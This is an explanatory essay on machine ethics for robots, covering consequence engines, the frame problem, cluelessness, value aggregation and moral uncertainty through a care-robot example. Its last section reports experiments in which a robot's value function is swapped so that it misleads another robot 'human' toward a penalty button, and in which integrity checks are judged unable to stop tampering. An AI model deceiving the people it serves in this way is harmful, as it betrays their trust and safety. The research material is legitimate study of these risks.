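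The experiment was a proof of principle. The team programmed the position of the hole into the simulation, and a laptop ran the simulator because the robot's computer wasn't powerful enough. Follow-up work tried to make the engine's behaviour easier to check. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) describes the score as a weighted sum of the robot's distance from its goal, its distance from the proxies, and the danger to each. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), researchers verified the system by converting these numbers into logical comparisons of how severe each outcome was and whether a human or a robot suffered it.

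The Ethical Layer, which made a humanoid robot follow Asimov's laws, grew out of the same work. In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) reduced the number of moves from about 30 to at most five. The robot could go to two marked locations in the room or to three points along the proxy's expected path, excluding any point it could not reach before the proxy. Vanderelst and Winfield cite research suggesting that people compare no more than two or three strategies at a time.

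Their layer ran about once a second. It used the direction of the proxy's gaze to work out where it was going, then predicted how far from the danger the proxy would end up. The proxy's safety score rose with that distance on a scale from 0 to 1, passing 0.75 at about 36 centimetres. If the proxy's safety score was 0.75 or lower, it became the move's total score. If it was higher, the total score depended on the robot's own safety and on whether the robot was following an order.

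The layer enforced the best move only if its score beat the next best by at least 0.2, so small errors in the scores could not make the robot switch back and forth. This could prevent the indecision seen in 2014, but Vanderelst and Winfield tested the layer with only one proxy. If two proxies were in equal danger, the two rescues would score nearly the same from the start. Under the published rule, the layer would then enforce neither, and the robot might continue towards its original goal.

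Accurate prediction can also help a robot cause harm, because it lets the robot work out which actions would put someone in danger. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016) shows that a builder can easily modify a robot with an Ethical Layer so that it competes with a human or acts aggressively.

Researchers also used simulators like these to make robots navigate more safely and imitate one another's goals, according to *Experiments in Artificial Culture* (2021). Ethical robots have stayed in the laboratory, however, and Winfield (2025) writes in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* that there probably won't be any in the real world for some years.

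### Working out which effects matter

The consequence engine predicted little more than where a few robots would be in ten seconds. Vanderelst and Winfield say that a good enough model of the human may be the hardest part of the Ethical Layer to build. A care robot would have to predict a patient's annoyance, relief and trust, and its actions could change thousands of other things in the home. Finding the few changes that matter is part of what philosophers call the frame problem.

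The philosopher Dennett, in *Cognitive Wheels*, uses three imaginary robots to explain the problem. The spare battery of the first robot, R1, is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. R1 pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1's memory includes this fact, but its program doesn't infer that pulling the wagon will also move the bomb, and the bomb goes off.

The designers build R1D1, which works out the side effects of its plans. The bomb goes off when R1D1 has just proved that pulling the wagon out won't change the colour of the walls and is starting on another useless proof.

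The designers then build R2D1, which labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant and ignores the irrelevant ones. The bomb goes off again while R2D1 sits outside the room, adding thousands of implications to its list of things to ignore. R2D1 saves no time because it has to examine every implication before labeling it.

Better probabilities would not have helped R1D1. Dennett imagines giving it the exact probability of every effect it could detect, including 0.7864 that the wheels will make a noise and 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. It would still have to find the fact about the bomb among all the others in time. The care robot could therefore have a perfect outcome model, P(o|s,a), and still fail by looking up the wrong outcomes.

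### The part that logicians solved

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes introduced the frame problem in 1969 as a narrower problem, that of describing the effects of actions in logic without also listing everything that stays the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* uses the example of painting an object and then moving it. A person assumes that the object keeps its new colour, but a program using ordinary logic cannot conclude this unless somebody has told it that moving things doesn't change their colour.

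For M actions and N properties, a programmer would need to write almost M × N statements that a particular action doesn't change a particular property. A care robot with 20 actions and 500 properties would need nearly 10,000, including one that playing a recorded reminder doesn't move the bed.

The obvious shortcut is to assume by default that an action changes nothing unless there is evidence that it does. Ordinary logic cannot express this rule, because a new fact never cancels an earlier conclusion. If the robot later learned that it had moved the object into a pot of paint, it would have to withdraw its conclusion that the colour had stayed the same. Researchers developed logics that allow conclusions to be withdrawn. Early versions gave wrong answers even in simple cases, but several adequate solutions now exist, and the encyclopedia describes the technical problem as "more-or-less solved".

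A program also has to avoid checking every fact each time it acts. Many programs update only the facts that an action directly changes. If a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard, for example, it updates the cup's position. But if there was a spoon in the cup, the robot's records still place the spoon in the cupboard. R1 made the same mistake with the bomb.

### Knowing what to ignore

These solutions don't give the robot a way to identify which facts bear on its decision. *Cognition in Context* (Wheeler, 2008) describes the broader frame problem as the difficulty of explaining how non-magical systems are sensitive to context-dependent relevance. Suppose the patient's calendar shows a blood test tomorrow morning, and she must not take this tablet in the 12 hours before it. Her calendar has nothing to do with her medication on most evenings, but tonight it provides the best reason to accept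 her refusal.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that almost any fact could turn out to be relevant, so a builder could never write a complete list of rules like "check for blood tests". Adding rules about which rules apply wouldn't solve the problem, because the robot would have to recognise what kind of situation it was in, and to do that it would need to know which features were relevant.

One reply is that people miss things too, so a robot doesn't need to find every relevant fact. A sensible limit on its search might make it about as reliable as a nurse. Fodor accepted that people have limits but objected that this doesn't explain where to set the robot's. A limit that excludes the colour of the walls is useful, but it could be dangerous if it also excludes the calendar.

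Dennett also considers giving robots scripts, which are stored descriptions of what to expect and look out for in typical situations. A script for refused tablets might cover pain, nausea and trouble swallowing. He argues that such systems do well while events follow the script but often can't recover when something unusual happens. A programmer can add the blood test to the script after it causes a mistake, but the robot would still be unprepared for other unexpected events.

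### How far learned models help

Large language models handle relevance through training, which adjusts their internal numbers so that the words they are given affect which words they produce next. Nobody gives them a rule linking wagons to bombs or blood tests to medication. If the robot passes a model the calendar entry and a description of the refusal, the model may well mention the blood test without going through everything else it could have mentioned.

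This avoids much of R1D1's difficulty, because the model doesn't have to prove thousands of useless statements before it reaches a useful one. But many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, so the builder still has to limit how long they continue. The model also can't use a calendar entry that the robot never gave it, so something still has to decide which records to retrieve.

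Recent test results are mixed. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues found in 2025 that language models generally did better than non-experts on standard moral stories. But on their new stories, which included irrelevant details, several of the models did significantly worse than people. The 2026 study of moral sensitivity was more encouraging because the models' lists of morally relevant features stayed largely stable.

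Both studies tested whether models could pick out what matters in a written story, not whether they could predict what would happen in a patient's home, where the most important fact may not be in any text. A language model is therefore a good source of possible consequences for the care robot to consider, but the robot can't rely on it to find them all. Known dangers, such as medication limits before a blood test, still need a separate check.

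### Looking an hour ahead or a month ahead

Even if the robot knows which effects matter, its builder has to decide how far ahead it should count them, a limit called the time horizon. The care robot's original scores count effects up to the patient's response to a reminder given in an hour. If the horizon were half an hour, that reminder would fall outside it and score 0, so the robot would remind her now, which scores 0.2.

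Suppose the builder extends the horizon to a month. The patient keeps refusing because the tablets are hard to swallow, and with a liquid version she would take six doses that she would otherwise miss. If the robot calls the nurse, there is a 0.5 chance that the nurse finds the problem and arranges the change. The daughter has a 0.2 chance of doing so. Reminding the patient straight after a refusal has a 0.2 chance of making her distrust the robot, and she would then miss four more doses over the month. Each dose is still worth 2.

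| Option | Score over an hour | Later effects | Score over a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remind now | 0.2 | −2 × 4 × 0.2 = −1.6 | −1.4 |
| Remind in an hour | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Call the nurse | −0.2 | 2 × 6 × 0.5 = 6 | 5.8 |
| Message the daughter | −0.8 | 2 × 6 × 0.2 = 2.4 | 1.6 |

The two options that score worst over an hour score best over a month. The result doesn't depend much on the exact chance that the nurse solves the problem. Calling her beats waiting as long as that chance is above 1 in 12, because the later benefit is then more than 1.

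It does depend on what the robot will do on other days. The table assumes that if the robot doesn't call the nurse tonight, nobody will solve the problem this month. Suppose instead that the nurse is due to visit tomorrow, and that the robot can tell her then, in private. This interrupts nobody and has only a 0.2 chance of embarrassing the patient, which costs 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. Waiting a day also loses a thirtieth of the later benefit, leaving 5.8. If the robot reminds the patient in an hour and tells the nurse tomorrow, the total is:

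0.8 − 0.4 + 5.8 = 6.2

This is better than calling the nurse tonight. With a longer horizon, the robot therefore has to forecast more of its own choices as well as more of the patient's future.

### Effects beyond any forecast

A month is an arbitrary limit too, and some effects of an action may continue for centuries. The philosopher James Lenman used this fact to argue against consequentialism. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* set out his argument in three steps:

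1. Some actions affect which people will exist in the future. The effects of these actions, and of the actions that help cause them, plausibly spread very widely and in ways nobody can trace.
2. Many of the most morally important actions are of this kind, and a great many seemingly unimportant ones help cause them.
3. The effects we can foresee are therefore a drop in the ocean compared with all the effects of these actions.

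Calling the nurse could be one of these actions. If the call makes her get home ten minutes later, she and her partner may conceive a different child. That child may have thousands of descendants, each of whom will affect other people. The robot's table gives −0.8 for interrupting the nurse and leaves out these effects.

Lenman concludes that consequentialism cannot guide us if it makes the right action depend on all these effects. Philosophers call this the problem of cluelessness. In slides for a talk on cluelessness, Greaves points out that rejecting consequentialism doesn't avoid the problem, because consequences matter on any plausible moral theory. A robot with a duty to prevent harm, for example, would still have to consider harm in the distant future.

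### When unknown effects cancel out

The most common reply is that effects we know nothing about don't change an action's expected value. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, an essay with the same title as Lenman's paper, argues that high stakes we can't see don't change ordinary expected-value judgements.

Over a month, calling the nurse scores 5 more than reminding the patient in an hour. Suppose that calling could also make the distant future better or worse by a million points, and that the two are equally likely. The expected difference is then:

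5 + 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 5

The robot should still call the nurse, but there is only an even chance that calling will turn out better, because the million points will outweigh the 5 whether they count for or against calling. Anyone who thinks the right action is the one with the best actual results must accept that nobody will ever know whether the robot acted rightly. This is less of a problem for a builder, who only needs a reason to prefer one option before the robot acts.

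The reply treats the good and bad effects as equally likely because we have no reason to expect one more than the other. This is the principle of indifference, and philosophers distrust it because its answers can depend on how we divide up the possibilities. If the future could be "better" or "worse", each gets a probability of one half, but adding "about the same" reduces each to one third.

In this case, though, the robot only needs the two actions to be symmetrical. For every story in which calling the nurse leads to a great scientist and waiting leads to a dictator, there is an equally plausible story in which the outcomes are swapped. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves calls cases like this "simple cluelessness" and argues that they are not a serious problem.

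### When unknown effects do not cancel out

Greaves thinks that other cases, which she calls complex cluelessness, are a real problem. In these cases we have some reasons to expect one action to have better long-run effects and some reasons to favor the other, but we don't know how to weigh them. Charities often face this problem. For example, handing out mosquito nets saves children's lives, which may affect the size of the population and the economy for generations. There are serious arguments both that these effects would be good and that they would be bad, and we can't assume that the arguments cancel out exactly.

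The same can happen on a smaller scale in the care robot's work. Suppose every call to the nurse goes on the patient's record, and tonight's call would raise the chance that she has to move to a nursing home within a year by 0.05. She might be safer there, or she might be miserable away from her own home. If the move goes well it is worth 400, and if it goes badly −400. Where p is the probability that it goes well, calling the nurse now scores:

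5.8 + 0.05 × (400p − 400(1 − p)) = 20(2p − 1) + 5.8

| Probability that the move goes well | Score for calling the nurse | Score for reminding in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −2.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.375 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.7 | 13.8 | 0.8 |

If the builder uses 0.5, the robot should call the nurse. But having no good way to estimate the chances is different from having evidence that they are even. Some philosophers therefore use a range of probabilities when they lack a good estimate, here perhaps 0.3 to 0.7. One option is then clearly better only if it scores higher across the whole range. Calling the nurse does not, so the calculation doesn't settle which option is better.

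Ranges of probabilities reflect the builder's ignorance more accurately, but the robot then needs another rule to choose an action. A robot that compares the worst scores would wait, since 0.8 is better than −2.2, while one that compares the best scores would call. The choice of rule therefore has moral consequences of its own.

Philosophers also disagree about whether ranges are needed. In *Simplifying cluelessness*, Trammell (2019) notes that some people find the case for ranges hard to understand, or doubt that they make an important difference to decisions. He describes cluelessness without ranges but still thinks standard decision theory cannot handle it. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

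Some defenders of consequentialism reply to Lenman without relying on indifference. *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) argues that we have good statistical reasons to expect certain patterns of action to have better consequences than others. This argument suits a robot that makes similar decisions every evening. The robot may never learn what one call to a nurse led to, but a care service could compare patients whose robots report refusals early with patients whose robots wait. Such a comparison could cover several years but not centuries.

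In *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, Dorsey (2012) compares the objection to general scepticism. Most people don't conclude that there is no outside world just because we might know nothing about it, and he thinks cluelessness should trouble consequentialists no more than that. If he is right, consequentialism could still be true, but that wouldn't help a builder predict what an action would lead to.

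### Discounting and cutting off the future

A builder can also discount distant effects, which means multiplying their value by a number below 1 for each period of delay. Suppose the later benefit of calling the nurse is spread evenly over 30 days, at 0.2 a day. If each day counts for 90% as much as the day before, calling scores about 1.5 and still beats waiting. At 80%, calling scores only 0.6, so the robot waits.

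The length of the discount period matters as much as the percentage. Programs that learn from rewards often discount at every step. If a robot makes two decisions a second, as the consequence engine does, and counts each step for 99% as much as the one before, an effect a minute away has about 30% of its full weight, and an effect an hour away has practically none.

Discounting keeps the distant future from dominating the sum, but it is hard to justify morally. At a rate of 5% a year, a hundred deaths a century from now count for less than one death today, although each death is just as bad for the person who dies. The usual defence is that distant effects are less certain. That is a good reason to give them lower probabilities in the outcome model, but if the builder has already done so, discounting them as well counts the same uncertainty twice.

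A fixed cut-off has a similar fault, since it gives full weight to an effect on the last day of the month and none to an effect the next morning. Chess programs also need a cut-off because they usually can't follow a game to its end, so they look some moves ahead and estimate how good the resulting position is. The care robot could likewise look only an hour ahead and give 12 points to finding out why the patient refuses, the value of six future doses at 2 points each. With a 0.5 chance that the nurse finds out, calling her would again score 5.8. The robot would no longer have to simulate the month, but somebody would have to work out beforehand what the situation at the end of the hour was worth.

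## Putting a value on each outcome

Even if the care robot could foresee exactly what each action would lead to, its builder would still have to write the value function, V(o). To do that, the builder must decide which effects are good or bad in themselves, whose gains and losses count, how one person's gain compares with another's loss, and whether goods as different as health and privacy belong on one scale.

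Small changes in these decisions can change what the robot does. In the original table, calling the nurse scored −0.2 and reminding the patient in an hour scored 0.8. Suppose another builder leaves out the interruption to the nurse, because answering calls is her job, and rates the patient's embarrassment at −1 instead of −2.

| Change to the table | Score for calling the nurse | What the robot does |
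|---|---|---|
| None | −2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.8 = −0.2 | Waits |
| Leave out the nurse | −2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.8 = 0.6 | Waits |
| Rate embarrassment at −1 | −1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.3 | Waits |
| Make both changes | −1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.8 = 1.1 | Calls the nurse |

With either change alone, the robot still waits, but with both it calls. A builder could defend both changes, and a perfect forecast would not help decide whether they are right.

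### Comparing one person's gain with another's

The table subtracts the nurse's points from the patient's, which makes sense only if a point means the same for both. But a stoical nurse might call an interruption "somewhat" unpleasant when the patient would call it "very" unpleasant. If each of the nurse's points equals w of the patient's and embarrassment is set at −1, calling the nurse scores 1.1 − 0.8w, which is higher than the score for waiting only if w is below 0.375.

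MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, treat it as common sense that we can compare how strongly different people want things, though they note that economists have long argued about it. A builder might try to avoid this comparison by scoring each person's best outcome 1 and worst outcome 0, but a nurse who might lose five minutes of her break would then count as much as a patient who might die.

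Another way to avoid it is to rank people. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* describes a programming language for consequence engines that sets priorities first among individuals and then among outcomes. A care robot that always put its patient first would wake a nurse to spare the patient slight discomfort. The researchers call the language too simple for many situations, especially when a home robot has to weigh privacy against reporting a problem.

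Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, propose four conditions for any method of combining values into one:

- A single value comes out unchanged.
- Adding a neutral value makes no difference.
- Adding a good value raises the result.
- Improving one of the values never lowers the result.

A sum like Jeremy's meets all four, but an average does not. Two effects worth 2 each have an average of 2, and adding a third effect worth 1 lowers it to about 1.67. Judging an outcome by its worst-off person also fails, because adding someone who scores 1 to someone who scores 2 lowers the result from 2 to 1.

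Baum and Slavkovik call these conditions minimal and widely accepted. But many people think a machine should look after the worst-off person first, which is a reasonable rule for comparing outcomes that affect the same people. Baum and Slavkovik also acknowledge that some philosophers reject combining values altogether, most famously John Taurek, who asked in 1977 whether the numbers should count.

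### Goods that may not share a scale

Even when only one person is affected, an action may promote one good and damage another. Baum and Slavkovik give the example of a program that moderates social media posts and has to decide whether to remove "Napalm Girl", a famous Vietnam War photograph of a naked child. They mark each option as favourable (+), unfavourable (−) or neutral on three considerations.

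| Consideration | Remove the post | Keep the post |
|---|---|---|
| The photo shows a naked child | + | − |
| The photo is in the public domain | neutral | + |
| The photo is a historical document | − | + |

The program's decision depends on how it combines the marks:

- If it counts favourable marks, keeping the post wins by two to one.
- If it goes by the most decisive consideration for each option, and this is history for removing the post and the child's nudity for keeping it, both options get a minus and tie.
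- If an option needs at least two favourable marks to be permissible, only keeping the post is permissible.
- If a single unfavourable mark rules an option out, neither is permissible.

Some philosophers think that goods such as dignity and truth are incommensurable, meaning no common unit measures both. If they are right, any exchange rate between the two is arbitrary. *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek, 2024) avoids exchange rates by giving each value its own threshold. A fact about the world is acceptable to an agent only if it reaches the threshold on every value. For example, if the care robot required 2 points on both health and privacy, it would accept a result with 2 points on each but reject one with 10 on health and 1 on privacy.

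Thresholds suit goods we don't want to trade off against each other, but several actions may pass them all, and Wyner and colleagues leave the choice between those actions for future work. Wyner and colleagues also allow indeterminate ratings, and a fact with one passes automatically. If nobody had rated "the daughter knows about the refusal" for privacy, the robot would treat it as acceptable. A care robot would be safer if a missing rating counted as a failure until somebody filled it in.

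### Combining reasons and combining opinions

Baum and Slavkovik divide a machine's moral reasoning into three stages. In moral evaluation, the machine identifies what matters morally about each option and rates the options so that it can compare them. In moral assessment, it classifies them, for example as permissible, forbidden or obligatory. In moral decision, it chooses a permissible option, perhaps considering efficiency or the user's preferences, and carries it out. It needs a fallback, such as asking a person, if no option is permissible.

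The list-and-pick design uses one number for all three stages. The scores for the two reminders, 0.2 and 0.8, don't show whether reminding the patient now would be wrong or only slightly worse than waiting. A builder could add an assessment stage that permits every option scoring above 0. Both reminders would pass, and the robot could let the patient choose when to be reminded. The builder would then have to justify putting the threshold at 0.

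Baum and Slavkovik also distinguish moral aggregation, which combines the considerations that bear on a decision, from social aggregation, which combines different people's judgements or preferences about it. For example, the interruption to the nurse's round counts against calling her in moral aggregation, while her view that the robot should call her anyway is an input to social aggregation.

Since people disagree about morality, many AI developers rely on social aggregation, such as training systems on the preferences of many human raters. Baum and Slavkovik argue that this moves the moral choices elsewhere and can hide them. Somebody still has to decide who gets a say, how to record their views and how to combine them.

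Suppose the patient, the nurse and the daughter vote on three of the robot's options.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Wait | Call the nurse | Message the daughter |
| Nurse | Message the daughter | Wait | Call the nurse |
| Daughter | Call the nurse | Message the daughter | Wait |

Two of the three prefer waiting to calling the nurse, two prefer calling the nurse to messaging the daughter, and two prefer messaging the daughter to waiting. Whichever option the robot chooses, a majority would prefer a different one. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can always give a consistent group ranking and also meet three reasonable conditions:

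- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person always gets their way.

A vote can also settle something that isn't the voters' business. Suppose 700 out of 1,000 people surveyed think that a daughter should know when her mother refuses medicine, but this patient disagrees. If the robot follows the survey, it treats the patient's wishes about her own privacy as one vote in a thousand. Baum and Slavkovik draw on the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that some decisions should belong to individuals. Sen also showed that no procedure can always leave such decisions to individuals and meet other desirable conditions too.

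Mixing the two kinds of aggregation can also count the same thing twice. If the people surveyed already allowed for the nurse's workload when they answered, a robot that adds their opinion to the table and then subtracts 0.8 for the nurse counts her workload twice.

Baum and Slavkovik want builders who use social aggregation to state and defend the moral choices behind it, and to let others challenge those choices. They don't want builders to give it up; a vote at least gives other people a say in what the builder would otherwise decide alone.

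### When the builder is unsure which moral theory is right

A builder who can't decide between moral theories can give each one a weight. MacAskill and colleagues recommend a method called maximising expected choiceworthiness. An action's choiceworthiness is a number for how strongly a theory favours it, written t(a) for theory t. The builder's credence in the theory, c(t), is how likely the builder thinks it is to be true. The rule is to choose the action with the highest total:

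expected choiceworthiness of a = Σ c(t) × t(a), summed over all theories t

Suppose the builder has a credence of 0.7 in a theory that scores the care robot's options only by their effects on well-being over a month. The builder has a credence of 0.3 in a second theory, under which it is seriously wrong to tell anyone about a patient's refusal without the patient's consent.

| Option | Well-being theory (0.7) | Privacy theory (0.3) | Expected choiceworthiness |
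|---|---|---|---|
| Call the nurse | 5.8 | −10 | 1.06 |
| Remind in an hour | 0.8 | 0 | 0.56 |

The robot calls the nurse. If the builder's credence in the well-being theory were below two thirds, the robot would wait.

MacAskill and colleagues object to the simpler approach of following whichever theory seems most likely, because the result then depends on how one counts theories. In their example, Sophie can kill one person to save ten. She has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism, which permits the killing, and 0.4 in a theory that forbids it. She then learns that utilitarianism has two slightly different versions and gives each a credence of 0.3. The theory that seems most likely to her now forbids the killing, although her doubts about killing have not changed.

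Choosing the option most likely to be permissible avoids this problem, but it ignores how much is at stake. MacAskill and colleagues describe a case in which Susan thinks chimpanzee welfare is equally likely to matter a great deal or not at all. Two of her options are each permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other. A third is slightly wrong on both. They think she should choose the third, even though she is certain it is wrong, because it avoids the risk of doing something far worse.

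Their main argument for the method is that we should treat moral doubt like doubt about facts. Sophie also wonders whether to eat chicken. She thinks it would be wrong if chickens were persons, but she isn't sure they are, and she can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. It would be odd if what she should eat depended on which kind of doubt she had.

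Critics object that different moral theories share no unit. If the builder multiplies all the privacy theory's numbers by 10, the theory still ranks the options in the same order, and it gives no reason to prefer one scale to the other. But calling the nurse now scores −100 under that theory instead of −10. The expected choiceworthiness of calling falls to 0.7 × 5.8 − 0.3 × 100 = −25.94, so the robot waits. It would call only if the builder were more than 95% sure of the well-being theory.

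MacAskill and colleagues reply that some comparisons are easy. For example, one version of utilitarianism might count only humans, while another also counts animals at half the value of a human. Both give humans the same value, so a world with 100 humans and 800 animals naturally scores 100 on the first theory and 500 on the second. A rule that rescaled every theory to run from 0 to 100 would give the 100 humans only 20 points on the second theory, for no good reason. The philosopher Christian Tarsney similarly argues that theories with enough principles in common often allow precise comparisons.

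This reply shows that the objection doesn't hold for every pair of theories. It is less useful for the care robot, because the well-being and privacy theories differ on what makes an action wrong. The builder could look for an act that is equally wrong under both, such as scalding the patient, and set the scales so that it gets the same number from each. But the builder would have to defend the claim that the act is equally wrong under both.

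Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, add that the weights should depend on the situation. They imagine a firefighting robot in a hospital under military blockade. It can save either an unconscious patient or a supply of insulin that many diabetics may need if the blockade lasts. The robot has too little time and computing power to predict the blockade well, so they give less weight to the utilitarian score for saving the insulin, but not to the one for saving the patient.

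Using different weights for different actions can give a strange result. Suppose two options get 10 and 8 from a utilitarian theory and 2 and 1 from a duty-based one, so both theories prefer the first option. If that option's consequences are hard to predict, its weights might be 0.1 and 0.9, while the other option keeps 0.5 for each:

first option: 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8

second option: 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 1 = 4.5

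The robot picks the option that both theories rank lower. Szabo and Modgil show that many methods of this kind can do the same, though they don't consider it necessarily a fault. It gives builders a good reason to put uncertainty about consequences into the outcome model instead. A poor forecast would then affect the theories that depend on it without changing how much anyone believes them.

### Wrongs that are not bad outcomes

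Suppose the robot has promised the patient never to tell her daughter about a refusal. Tonight the daughter could give good advice, and the patient would never find out that the robot had asked. Telling the daughter would lead to the better outcome, but most people would say the promise still counts for something. A right can also count against the action with the better outcome. The patient has a right to know what she is swallowing, even if a tablet hidden in her yoghurt would do her good.

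Intentions are even harder to find in an outcome. Under the doctrine of double effect, causing harm as a side effect can be permissible even if causing the same harm as a means to a goal is not. Lindner and colleagues apply their formal version of the doctrine to two cases. In the trolley problem, the lever diverts the trolley to a side track with one man on it. In a variant, pushing a large man off a bridge stops the trolley and kills him.

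In this model, pulling the lever and pushing the man both lead to a final state worth 4, because five people survive (+5) and one dies (−1). Doing nothing leads to −4 in both cases. A value function based only on these final states therefore supports pushing as strongly as pulling.

To tell a means from a side effect, the program removes the harm from the plan and checks whether the goal would still be achieved. If the man on the side track survived, the five would still be safe, so his death is a side effect. If the man on the bridge didn't die on the track, the trolley would hit the five, so his death is a means. Pulling the lever therefore passes this test, but pushing the man doesn't. Pushing also fails a separate condition because the model marks it as bad in itself.

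The care robot could face a similar choice when a patient refuses medicine. It might call the nurse while visitors are in the room because she can bring a version that is easier to swallow, although this will embarrass the patient. Or it might announce the refusal to the visitors to embarrass the patient into giving in. Both plans could end with the medicine taken and the patient embarrassed, but only the second relies on the embarrassment to work.

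### Writing a rule as a penalty

A defender of the list-and-pick design can reply that the value function should include each of these wrongs. If breaking a promise is wrong, the builder can subtract points for it, but it is hard to decide how many.

Hooker and Kim criticise finite penalties in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*. In their reconstruction of one case from the medication system that Anderson and Anderson used to demonstrate GenEth, notifying an overseer scores +1 for doing good and −2 for violating the patient's autonomy. This works when only the patient stands to benefit. But if a company could raise its share price by giving false evidence that sends an innocent manager to prison, and 10,000 shareholders would each gain one point, the penalty for violating the manager's autonomy would have to be −10,001 to prevent this. Hooker and Kim see no reason why the value of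 the manager's autonomy should depend on how many people would profit from violating it.

Even if the penalty were set at −10,001 from the start, the gains of 10,002 shareholders would outweigh it. Some people would accept such a trade in an emergency, because they think it right to break a promise to save thousands of lives. But adding up values lets thousands of small gains count as much as a few large ones, so a value function that permits breaking a promise to save lives may also permit jailing the manager for the sake of dividends.

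Hooker and Kim also dispute whether notifying the overseer deserves a penalty at all. They think it violates autonomy only if it interferes with something the patient plans to do, for example because she would lose privileges. Even then, there is no violation if she agreed to the arrangement beforehand and had a real alternative.

A builder who wants a rule that no benefit can outweigh might set the penalty at minus infinity. But any chance of breaking the rule, however small, then makes the expected value minus infinity:

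0.000001 × (−∞) + 0.999999 × 2 = −∞

Suppose the rule forbids revealing the refusal to anyone. If the robot gives a reminder, a visitor might overhear it, and if the robot does nothing, a visitor might notice the untouched tablet. Every option carries some risk and therefore scores minus infinity, so a one-in-a-million risk ties with a certainty. Stenseke's search again returns no action, because no score is higher than its starting value of minus infinity, which was meant to ensure that it always picks one. Actions with no risk also cause trouble, because standard computer arithmetic gives "not a number" as the result of zero times infinity.

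The problem also arises when the builder is unsure which moral theory is right. If the builder has a credence of just 0.01 in a theory that assigns deception a value of minus infinity, that theory outweighs all the others whenever there is any risk of deception.

Another approach is to rank the theories. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) gives an example in which a utilitarian theory favors stealing insulin and an absolutist theory favors waiting. These conflict, so the agent follows whichever theory the people it acts for rank higher. This avoids infinite numbers. But if the higher-ranked theory compares chances of breaking a rule, a difference of one in a million outweighs any benefit, and the lower-ranked theory matters only when the chances are exactly equal.

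The builder could instead ignore risks below a threshold, such as 1%. But a robot that accepts a 0.9% risk every evening has about a 60% chance of breaking the rule at least once in 100 evenings.

### Putting the rule into the outcome

The strongest reply starts by describing outcomes in more detail. "The daughter gives good advice" and "the daughter gives good advice after the robot breaks its promise" become different outcomes, and V can rank the second lower. Philosophers call this approach consequentializing, because it restates a theory of duties or rights as a theory about which outcomes to prefer.

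A robot that minimises broken promises should break one of its own to stop two other robots from breaking theirs, which a duty to keep promises doesn't usually allow. A defender of the design can answer this objection by letting V depend on who acts, so that only this robot's broken promises count. The robot might still break one promise now to avoid breaking two next week. V can therefore also depend on time, so that what the robot does now counts for more than anything it will do later.

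The same method works for any theory that ranks the options in each situation. If the description of every outcome includes the situation and the action that led to it, no two actions share an outcome. The builder can then give each outcome a number that matches the theory's ranking, and the robot will choose the action the theory ranks highest. The description can also include intentions, by recording whether a harm was a means to the goal.

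This is a good answer to the objection that only utilitarians can use the machinery. It also partly answers the complaint about finite penalties, because the penalty can vary with the situation. But V then no longer measures how good the world is, and it isn't impartial, since the same broken promise gets a different number depending on who broke it.

Consequentializing also can't help a builder who doesn't yet know what is right, because the builder must already know how the theory ranks the options in order to choose the numbers. The numbers therefore can't be the reason for the ranking. When outcomes are uncertain, the sizes of the gaps between the numbers matter too, and a ranking of outcomes that are sure to happen doesn't determine them. The builder still has to decide how a small chance of breaking a promise compares with a definite benefit.

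### The same machinery with another value function

V is a separate part, so anyone who can edit the program can replace it. Vanderelst and Winfield demonstrate this in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* with a game for two humanoid robots. One robot stood in for a human and had to choose between two marked spots on the floor, which served as buttons. One button brought a reward and the other a penalty, and only the second robot knew which was which.

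The informed robot had five options: do nothing, go to the left or right button, or point to the left or right button. It repeatedly predicted where both robots would end up after each option, assuming that the "human" would go wherever it pointed. It then gave each robot a score between 0 and 1 that rose with its distance d from the wrong button:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

A robot standing on the wrong button scored about 0.08, and one a metre away scored more than 0.99. Vanderelst and Winfield changed only the line that turned these two scores into the value of an option.

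| Value of an option | What the robot did |
|---|---|
| The human's score | Pointed out the right button when the human headed for the wrong one, and otherwise did nothing |
| The robot's own score | Went to the right button itself, whatever the human did |
| Minus the human's score | Pointed to the wrong button when the human headed for the right one, and otherwise did nothing |

All three versions used the same list of options and the same predictions. The aggressive robot could mislead the "human" only because it could predict how the "human" would respond to its pointing, and the helpful robot needed the same prediction.

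Vanderelst and Winfield considered making robots check their ethical rules with a secure server and shut down if the check failed, but they thought this would not stop a determined designer or hacker. They conclude that engineering cannot prevent the misuse of robots, and that preventing it requires governance backed by legislation.

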